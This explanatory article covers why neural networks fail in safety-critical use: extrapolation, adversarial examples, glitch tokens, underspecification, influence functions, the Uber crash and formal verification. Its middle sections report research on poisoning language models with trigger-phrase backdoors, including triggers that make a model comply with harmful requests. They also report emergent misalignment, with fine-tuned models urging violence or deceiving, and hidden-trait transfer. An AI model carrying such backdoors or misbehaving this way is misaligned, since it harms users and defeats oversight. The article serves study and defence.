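For instance, suppose the scores of two classes start equal and draw apart by 0.5 for each unit of distance. The confidence is 73 per cent at a distance of 2, 99.3 per cent at 10 and 99.995 per cent at 20, whether or not the answer is right.

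To check the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9 per cent. The median factor was 1.5 for a network that classifies digits and 8.1 for one that classifies small photographs. However, pixel values have a maximum, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to inputs with fixed limits. On noise within the valid range, average confidence was 46 per cent for the digit network and 83 per cent for the photograph network, compared with 99 and 95 per cent on ordinary test images. A network that gave each of ten classes equal probability would have a confidence of 10 per cent.

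When Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised confident answers to them, average confidence on noise fell to 10 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary images. But multiplying the noise by a large enough factor still produced 99.9 per cent confidence. For photographs, the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

### Drifting towards a constant

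Experiments with images and text often show the opposite tendency. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on data increasingly unlike their training data, such as sketches instead of photographs, or skin images from patients in another country. Across eight datasets, the outputs tended to move towards a constant, which was often close to the best answer a network could give without using its input. For a classifier, that answer is the share of each class in the training data; for a network trained to estimate a number using squared error, it is the average of the training labels.

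Kang and colleagues trace the drift to how signals pass through the layers. Training fits the weights to the kinds of signal that training inputs produce. Signals from unfamiliar inputs match the weights less well and shrink from one layer to the next. By the last layers they are so small that the output depends mainly on the biases, which are the same for every input.

A constant output is cautious only if the training objective makes it so. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each action: 1 for naming the right class of a photograph, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, naming the same class every time earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier, while an ordinary classifier, trained only to name the right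 class, never abstained.

By the same logic, a network's estimate of the distance to a runway might drift towards the average distance in its training data. That average is not a safe estimate, but it would look plausible on a display. Rocha and colleagues regard such an output as more dangerous in one respect than an absurd one, because people are less likely to suspect it.

The drift also has exceptions. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces. When they blurred the images, its estimates moved towards the constant, but when they added speckled noise, its estimates moved away from the constant, towards higher ages. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

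The two results are compatible because the inputs differ from the training data in different ways. Hein and colleagues make the input larger without limit, while Kang and colleagues mostly change what an image or text contains. Rocha and colleagues expect runaway outputs from networks that take a few inputs, can output a number of any size and have no normalisation layers, which rescale signals between the other layers. They expect drift where inputs have many dimensions and something limits the signals or the output. Normalisation cannot fully explain the drift, because Kang and colleagues also saw signals shrink in networks without it. A limit on the output does not guarantee caution either, because softmax allows 100 per cent confidence in the wrong class. The noise results show a partial drift, with confidence lower than on ordinary images but still far above 10 per cent.

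For a small network that reads speed and height, an engineer can therefore expect straight-line errors outside the training range and can check whether each reading is within that range. For a camera network, the drift is only a tendency, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet specify when or how far anyone can rely on it.

### Whether a new activation pattern is a warning sign

Cofer describes generalisation in terms of inputs "between" the training points. With one input, as in the squaring network, the meaning is clear. With two, a point is between the others if it lies inside a rubber band stretched around them. The region inside the band is called the convex hull, and it can be defined in any number of dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that beyond about 100 dimensions a new input almost never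 falls inside the hull.

Suppose points are drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. By a known theorem, as d grows, a new point is almost certain to fall outside the convex hull of the training examples unless there are more than about 2^(d/2) / d of them. For d = 100, the number of pixels in a 10 by 10 grey image, that is about 11 trillion examples.

Most test images also fall outside the hull of the training images in the simplified description that a trained network computes, once enough of its numbers are included. Balestriero and colleagues randomly picked some of the 512 numbers that such a network computes for each image. With 10 numbers, at least 90 per cent of test images fell inside the hull. With 30, only 14 per cent did for handwritten digits, and at most 1 per cent for two sets of photographs. Networks that perform well on such tests are therefore extrapolating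 nearly all the time, in the geometrical sense. They may not be extrapolating far, since *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extent as "significant yet limited".

Activation patterns are just as likely to be new. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, found that in well-trained networks of ordinary size, almost every region that contained a training image contained only one. A new image will usually fall in a region with no training image. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, observe that test inputs to deep networks overwhelmingly produce patterns that no training input produced. But the number of patterns depends on the network. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) shows that this number is typically far below the theoretical maximum,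 and *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that the data can occupy even fewer patterns after training.

New patterns are usually not dangerous, or these networks would fail most of their tests. They are usually safe because neighbouring regions have nearly the same formula. A neuron switches on or off where its total is zero, so its contribution grows gradually from zero, and all the other neurons keep their weights. Examples in one region therefore help to determine the output in the regions around it, including those that contain no training examples.

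Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, measured how well a new activation pattern predicts error. They recorded the pattern in a 40-neuron layer of a digit-reading network for each training image the network classified correctly. They then looked for test images whose patterns matched none recorded for the class the network chose. The network misread 1.19 per cent of all test images.

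| How far the pattern differed from every recorded one | Share of test images | Share of those that the network misread |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one neuron | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| By at least two neurons | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| By at least three neurons | 0.60% | 31.66% |

The network read about 89 per cent of the images with new patterns correctly. These figures imply an error rate of about 0.4 per cent for images with familiar patterns, so mistakes were more than 25 times as common on images with new patterns. Images with familiar patterns still accounted for about three in ten of all the mistakes.

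The table also suggests that an input's degree of novelty matters more than whether it is novel at all. Ji and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by estimating how densely training examples surround each test input, judging closeness by the similarity of activation patterns. Discarding the inputs they estimated to be least reliable raised accuracy on the rest by up to 20 percentage points.

Patterns become less informative far from the data. When He and colleagues fed random inputs to small digit-reading networks, the inputs fell into fewer than one region for every five inputs. They suggest that training divides the space near the data into small regions and leaves distant regions mostly unchanged. Two inputs that have nothing in common except being unlike the training data may therefore share a pattern, as 6 and 10 do in the squaring network.

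The phrase "novel activations" in Cofer's argument includes most of the inputs that a network handles well, and it leaves out failures that occur under a familiar activation pattern. The argument still supports a weaker claim, that the developer cannot tell from a new pattern alone whether the output will be right.

### Small changes to familiar inputs

Adversarial examples show that a network can also fail on inputs close to its training data. They exploit the thousands of numbers in an image. Within a linear region, a change to the input changes a score by the sum of each weight times the change in its pixel value. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative one, so that the small effects add up.

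A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose each has a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 in the difference between two classes' scores, and an attacker may change each by 8/255 of the full range, or about 3 per cent. If the weights stay roughly the same over that short distance, the attacker can change the difference by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8, which is enough to turn 92 per cent confidence in the right class into 92 per cent confidence in the wrong one. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically altering the difference by only about 0.09. A tester who adds random noise to an image is therefore very unlikely to find the harmful change.

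Attacks of this size, which are standard in research, reduce an ordinary network's accuracy almost to zero. Researchers have improved on this mainly by training networks on adversarial examples. One of the best networks of 2020 classified 91 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 66 per cent under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised accuracy under attack to about 74 per cent. They estimated that people would reach only about 90 per cent, because some of the alterations change what the picture shows.

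Even these scores depend on the attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a re-examination of more than 50 defended networks in which most of the original claims were more than 10 percentage points too high. It also cites a comparison of 16 networks under nine kinds of attack, in which accuracy against the worst attack was below random guessing. A network's confidence does not reveal the problem either. In the experiments of Hein and colleagues, ordinary networks were on average at least 99.9 per cent confident about adversarial images, which was more confident than they were about unaltered ones.

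How much this matters for safety depends partly on whether anyone can mount an attack. Researchers have fooled networks by physically altering a stop sign, which any passer-by could do. Gariel and colleagues argue that nobody could systematically alter large parts of the view of an airborne camera looking for other aircraft. Without an attacker, the calculation above suggests that sensor noise will seldom happen to fall in the worst direction. But testing one image still doesn't amount to testing all the images that look the same. One of the properties Gariel and colleagues say a certified network needs is that its output doesn't change suddenly between nearly identical images.

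### Tokens that training missed

Some gaps in training data are easier to find. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The model calculates with a set of numbers for each token rather than with its letters, and training adjusts those numbers. Developers often compile the list from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a token on the list may hardly ever occur in training. Its numbers then stay close to their starting values, and training never fits the rest of the model to them.

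The best-known of these "glitch tokens" is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that some of OpenAI's GPT-3 models could not repeat it, and that one replied "distribute" instead. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes a way to find such tokens automatically. The method searches for tokens whose weights resemble those of tokens known to be unused, then asks the model to repeat each candidate. It found under-trained tokens in a wide range of models.

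A request to repeat a word is well inside the ODD of a general-purpose chatbot, so this is a failure of generalisation. Unlike with runway images, the developer has a complete list of the basic inputs. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, has 50,257 tokens, and a computer can test every one. But there are about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens, and most messages are much longer than two tokens.

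## How does unwanted behaviour get in through the training data?

Glitch tokens cause unwanted behaviour because they hardly appear in the training data. Training data can also cause unwanted behaviour when labels are wrong, or when an irrelevant feature accompanies the right answer. Several very different networks can fit the same data equally well, and an attacker can tamper with the data.

### Gaps in the data

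A developer can list every token but not every condition that an aircraft may meet. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) divide the description of an ODD into parameters and their ranges, such as altitude, and the relations between parameters, such as how landing speed depends on weather and visibility. The ranges can be fairly obvious, but they consider many of the relations almost impossible to define beforehand. Gaps are also easiest to overlook in combinations of conditions. Ten conditions with four levels each can combine in 4¹⁰ ways, or about a million. A dataset can include every level of every condition and still omit nearly all the combinations, as network A's training data did.

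In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in some random starting weights, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on the new camera than on the ordinary test set, and chance was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). For two of the versions, they also compared the network's confidence with how often the disease was present. The two versions gave nearly identical results on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different results on the new one.

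The gap was easy to find because somebody had recorded the camera type for each photograph. Developers cannot search their data for such a gap if they never thought to record the relevant condition.

### Wrong labels

The harm done by wrong labels depends on where they are. Suppose the horn should sound in 10,000 of the horn network's training examples, but 100 of these are labelled "off" by mistake. If the mistakes are spread evenly, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1 at every height, and a well-fitted network will be about 99 per cent confident in "on". But suppose all 100 mistakes come from flights on which the crew had muted the horn, and all are at heights between 130 and 140 feet, where the data contain only 120 examples. The best fit there is "off", with 83 per cent confidence. In both cases 99 per cent of the labels are correct, so a figure for overall label accuracy would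 not reveal the problem.

Network size also matters, because a very small network may have too few bends to fit such a narrow dip, and then it would not learn the mistake. The damage in this example stays near the wrong labels, but experiments described below show that training a language model on wrong answers about one subject can change its answers on others.

### Shortcuts

Even when every label is correct, a network can learn to rely on a shortcut, which is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but that the developer doesn't want the network to use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous, so ink predicted cancer. The network would be less useful in a clinic, where it is supposed to help before a doctor has made that judgement. A test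 set from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, because the ink would improve the network's score there too.

Ink was informative in those images, so training for accuracy favoured using it. In other cases a shortcut fits the data but does little to improve accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model from Google. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 separate times, training it further on a smaller dataset to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. For each of the resulting 100 networks, they checked whether it rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions.

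The networks differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. All were about equally good at the task, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. But the correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

### Equally accurate networks

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. Networks A and B are a small example. For a larger one, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, with different random seeds. They tested the copies on ordinary photographs and on strongly altered versions of the same photographs.

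| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation among the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones, a network one standard deviation above the average was almost five percentage points more accurate than a network one standard deviation below it. Scores on the ordinary test did not reliably predict which networks would be more accurate on the altered images. Two networks picked at random gave different answers for about 16 per cent of ordinary photographs, and for about 51 per cent of a separate collection showing everyday objects in unusual settings.

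More data helped but did not remove the variation. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger classifier first trained on a much bigger collection of images. The copies averaged 55.5 per cent accuracy on pixelated photographs, but their accuracy still varied several times as much there as on ordinary photographs.

All 50 copies of ResNet-50 would pass an acceptance test based on accuracy on ordinary images. D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding stress tests for each behaviour the application needs. These tests can separate good copies from bad ones, but only under the conditions somebody thought to test.

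### Poisoned data

Attackers can also plant examples in the training data. Language models are especially exposed because much of their training text comes from the public web. An attacker may want to create a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models impractical to poison.

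*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged the assumption that larger models take proportionally more poisoned documents to compromise. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents intended to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

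For the largest models, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If the other documents were about as long, one in 620,000 was poisoned. A reviewer reading documents at random would then need to read nearly two million to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Testing is not much more likely to find the backdoor. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a model a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The model kept writing in English after phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who tried one of those phrases would have seen no sign of the backdoor. The backdoor is like lines 4 and 5 of the horn program, except that there is no unexecuted line for a coverage tool to report.

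Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the output to test because they could measure it without further training, though it is not very useful to an attacker. They also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. An aircraft maker that collects its own images also gives attackers fewer opportunities than a developer who downloads text from the web.

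### Narrow training with broad effects

Faulty training examples can affect a model's behaviour on unrelated inputs, which data reviewers don't normally expect. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of insecure computer code. When they then asked it about subjects unrelated to programming, it sometimes recommended violence or argued for eradicating humanity. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

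A security specialist would have spotted the faults in the code, but would have expected a model that writes insecure programs, not one that recommends violence. Reading the code alone would not have been enough to predict the effect, because most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as educational, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Other researchers have since produced the effect with examples that look harmless individually. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions datasets of unusual aesthetic preferences and of facts that together imply a particular persona. An answer in one such dataset expresses a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

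Fine-tuning on bad advice can have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one on bad financial advice and one on bad sports advice. Each model answered 168 questions outside those subjects eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the financial model 34.5 per cent and the sports model 27.3 per cent.

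The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o. Of 12 openly available models, however, only 2 showed it with both of the random seeds they tried, and those 2 each had more than 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein also note that the original study found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions selected for their interesting results, but 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites another study of open models that found rates well below 1 per cent.

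Domingues and colleagues explain that such figures are difficult to compare because studies use different questions, judge models and thresholds for calling an answer misaligned, and some count answers that are merely incompetent. To reduce these problems, they fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets under one procedure and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using 3,202 test items. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained on the same prompts with acceptable answers, and this had almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. One might deceive more and another might discriminate more, so a safety case based on the overall rate could miss the behaviour that matters.

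Researchers have made some progress in predicting which prompts will draw harmful answers after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, recorded models' internal activity on both the fine-tuning examples and a set of test prompts. Test prompts whose activity was closer to the average for the fine-tuning data tended to receive more harmful answers afterwards. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could help to predict its later behaviour.

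Li and colleagues' figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from groups of prompts rather than single ones, from the best-performing layer of each model, and from prompts selected because a harmful answer was possible. Still, the work suggests that a reviewer should examine the data together with the model that will learn from them. The format of the data also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5 per cent.

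### Traits hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data in which, unlike bad medical advice, a reader would see nothing wrong. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student often acquired the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. This matters in practice because developers commonly train smaller or cheaper models to imitate the output of larger ones.

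van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with new traits. One model, from the Chinese developer Alibaba's Qwen family, named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers after training on numbers from an ordinary teacher. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Trump, it did so in about 78 per cent. The effect was not uniform. Some animals became less popular after training that should have favoured them, and a model from the French company Mistral was almost unaffected.

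van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from an ordinary teacher's. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A human reviewer would be unlikely to do better, but other statistical methods might. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same overall frequencies. In small models called Pythia, these substitutes still carried 40 to 92 per cent of the effect, so much of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. In a second family of models, OLMo, they carried only 5 to 36 per cent. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that can detect and prevent the transfer of a trait without harming the student's performance on its task.

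Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a popular, inexpensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the paper's experiments, the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model named the wolf as its favourite animal in about 50 per cent of answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent when given none.

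Tang and colleagues later found subliminal learning in a Pythia model when they trained all of its weights instead of using LoRA. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, though the effect was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students became more likely to name the chosen animal than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14 per cent of students did so, with a median increase of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. Both results can be right, because Tang and colleagues looked for occasional successes across many training runs.

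A careful review of the numbers would therefore have to cover which model generated them. If the developer records this and how that model behaves, a reviewer can check the record even when the data look harmless.

### Tracing an output back to its examples

When a network does something wrong, investigators may want to know which training examples were responsible. The most direct method is to remove an example, train the network again and see what changes. *LoRIF* (2026) reports doing this for 50 examples with a small version of GPT-2. Removing one example has so little effect that random variation in training can hide it, so the experiment used 50 random seeds. Each seed required one model trained on all the data and 50 models that each left out a different example, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

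Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The usual formula is

influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where z is a training example and z′ is the output under investigation. L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient ∇L lists how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. An example gets a high score if changing the weights to fit it better would also make the output in question more likely.

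A model with one weight, θ, which is also its output, shows what the formula approximates. If the training data are 1, 2 and 9, and the loss for each example z is L = ½(θ − z)², training sets θ to the average, 4. The gradient for the example 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, and the Hessian is 1. Dividing the gradient by the Hessian and by the number of examples, n, gives an estimated change of −5/3 from removing the 9, so θ should fall to about 2.33. Retraining without the 9 would set θ to 1.5, a fall of 5/2. The estimate divides by n where the exact answer divides by n − 1, so with 1,000 examples the two would differ by only 0.1 per cent.

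The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but developers usually stop training large networks before that. The Hessian is also too large to compute, because it has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries for a model with 13 billion weights. All practical methods replace it with something simpler.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. In late 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*). When only one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90 per cent of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact,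 fewer than 10 per cent of the right documents appeared in its top 50. A conventional search for matching words did well throughout, though it was helped by the distinctive words in each invented fact.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the loss. Language models normally train on the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The gradient of this loss is 1 − p times the gradient of another loss, −log(p / (1 − p)). If the model has learned a fact well and predicts the most important token with 99 per cent probability, that factor is 0.01, so the token contributes almost nothing to the score. Averaging over the whole document reduces its contribution further. Using the other loss, and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

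Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on what models learn in their main training. They removed every example of a grammatical construction or a fact from the data and trained a second model, to confirm that the first had learned it from those examples. They then checked whether three influence methods could find the removed examples. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which the 500 highest-scoring documents included one that supported the fact in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

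Redundancy is a problem for the whole approach. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though together they are the cause. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports on 270 small models trained with different groups of sentences removed, and acknowledges that influence scores may miss redundant groups. The 250 poisoned documents would present the same difficulty. High scores also do not guarantee that changing the data will help. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing examples or changing their weight in training.

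Even a perfect method would need an output to start from. Investigators could use it after an incident, and testers could use it once they had found a failure, but a certification authority could not use it to identify undiscovered failures.

### Causes outside the data

Cofer contrasts unintended behaviour that comes from identifiable code with unintended behaviour that comes from data. Many of these experiments also point to other causes. The 50 image classifiers were trained with the same data and code but different seeds. Nief and colleagues could strengthen or remove subliminal learning by changing the size of the LoRA addition. The network that abstained from naming noisy photographs learned to do so because of its loss function. Luettig and colleagues include the learning algorithm, its settings, the starting weights and the loss function among the influences on a network's behaviour.

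Schreiber and Goldstein trained a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on insecure code for 40 steps, and it became misaligned. In one run, they found no significant misalignment after 8 steps, when the model had acquired 93 per cent of the intended skill. Stopping early avoided emergent misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while preserving at least 90 per cent of that skill. For GPT-4o, training in smaller steps removed about three quarters of the misalignment. The developer chooses the number and size of the steps, and a reviewer can find both in the training program.

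A reviewer who finds a setting in the training program may still be unable to tell whether it is a fault. Nothing in the program indicates that 8 steps are safe and 40 are not; Schreiber and Goldstein had to measure the model's behaviour at each stage. A random seed is even less informative, because no reviewer could say why one is better than another. The effects of these choices are as hard to work out by reading the code as the effects of the data are by reading the data.

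The software around a neural network can turn a recognition error into an accident. In March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian.

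Unstable classification is the sort of failure that could come from training data. But the investigators also found problems in the design of the rest of the system:

- Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not recognise that she was steadily crossing the road.
- The designers had made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.
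- When the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it held back from braking for one second, a delay intended to prevent reactions to false alarms.
- Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

The board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because of a mobile phone, and that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed. Engineers could find all four design problems by reading the specification and the code, and fix them without retraining anything. Uber later removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

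## Can mathematical proof rule out unintended behaviour?

Reviewers can read the training data and program and still miss a fault in the finished network. Formal verification examines the network itself. An engineer specifies a property, such as "the output never exceeds 1", and a range of inputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, including every novel one in the range, whereas a test checks only one.

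### Bounding the output

Networks A and B, which both fit the three training examples for finding the larger of two numbers, are small enough to verify by hand. Their inputs lie between 0 and 1, so a correct output never exceeds 1.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. In network A, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. These ranges may be wider than the network's true output ranges, so the upper limit of 2 does not prove a fault. The verifier then searches for an input that breaks the property. The input (1, 1) is a counterexample because it gives 2.

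In network B, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂), the first neuron's total lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output has the same range, so the bounds on the sum are again 0 and 2. This time the alarm is false. The two outputs can't both be 1, because the first is 1 only when x₂ is 0 and the second only when x₂ is 1. Interval bounds miss this because they are calculated for each neuron separately, without accounting for the x₂ they share.

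A verifier can get closer by passing on formulas as well as ranges. If a neuron's total z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which meets it at both ends of the range. The second neuron in B simply outputs x₂, because x₂ is never negative. Therefore

output of B ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

This is linear bound propagation. It lowers the limit from 2 to 1.5, which is still too high. To finish the proof, the verifier splits the problem according to whether the first neuron is on:

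- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the neuron is on, and the output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the neuron is off, and the output is x₂, which is at most 1.

Every permitted input falls under one of these cases, so the property holds. The two formulas also show that B outputs the larger number everywhere.

### What a verifier's answer means

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. They can prove that B never exceeds 2, but a sound verifier using only these bounds would have to return "unknown" for a limit of 1. Ordinary testing has the opposite limitation, since a failed test disproves a property but no finite number of passed tests can prove one over a continuous range.

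Completeness takes a lot of computation because the number of cases can double with each neuron that could be either on or off. B had one such neuron, so it needed two cases. With *n* of them there may be up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on the hardest problems.

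In practice, verifiers avoid checking most of the cases. After each split they recalculate the bounds, and the tighter bounds often show that other neurons must be always on or always off in the remaining region. If the bounds prove the property there, the verifier doesn't split that region any further. This combination of splitting and bounding is called branch and bound.

A verifier can also split the inputs. Dividing B's input square into 100 smaller squares with sides of 0.1 reduces the interval limit from 2 to 1.1. Dividing each input into ten in the same way would produce 100,000 pieces for a network with five inputs. For a small colour photograph, which contains 3,072 numbers, the number of pieces would have 3,073 digits. Splitting inputs therefore suits networks that take input from a few sensors, while image networks usually require splitting on neurons.

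### Collision avoidance

The standard test case for these methods comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a very large number of encounters and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

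Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that this cannot rule out faults between the tested points.

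Their verifier, Reluplex, looks for an input that violates a property. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, by letting values break the ReLU rule temporarily and then repairing them. Suppose someone asks whether network A can output 1.5. In simplified form, the search could go like this:

1. Set every value to 0, then raise the output to 1.5.
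2. Raise the first neuron's output to 1.5, so that the sum is right.
3. Raise that neuron's total, and x₁ with it, to 1.5, so that the ReLU rule holds.
4. Lower x₁ to 1, its maximum, and make up the difference by setting x₂ to 0.5.

The result, (1, 0.5), is a counterexample, and the search found it without considering any cases separately. Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split on only about a tenth of the neurons.

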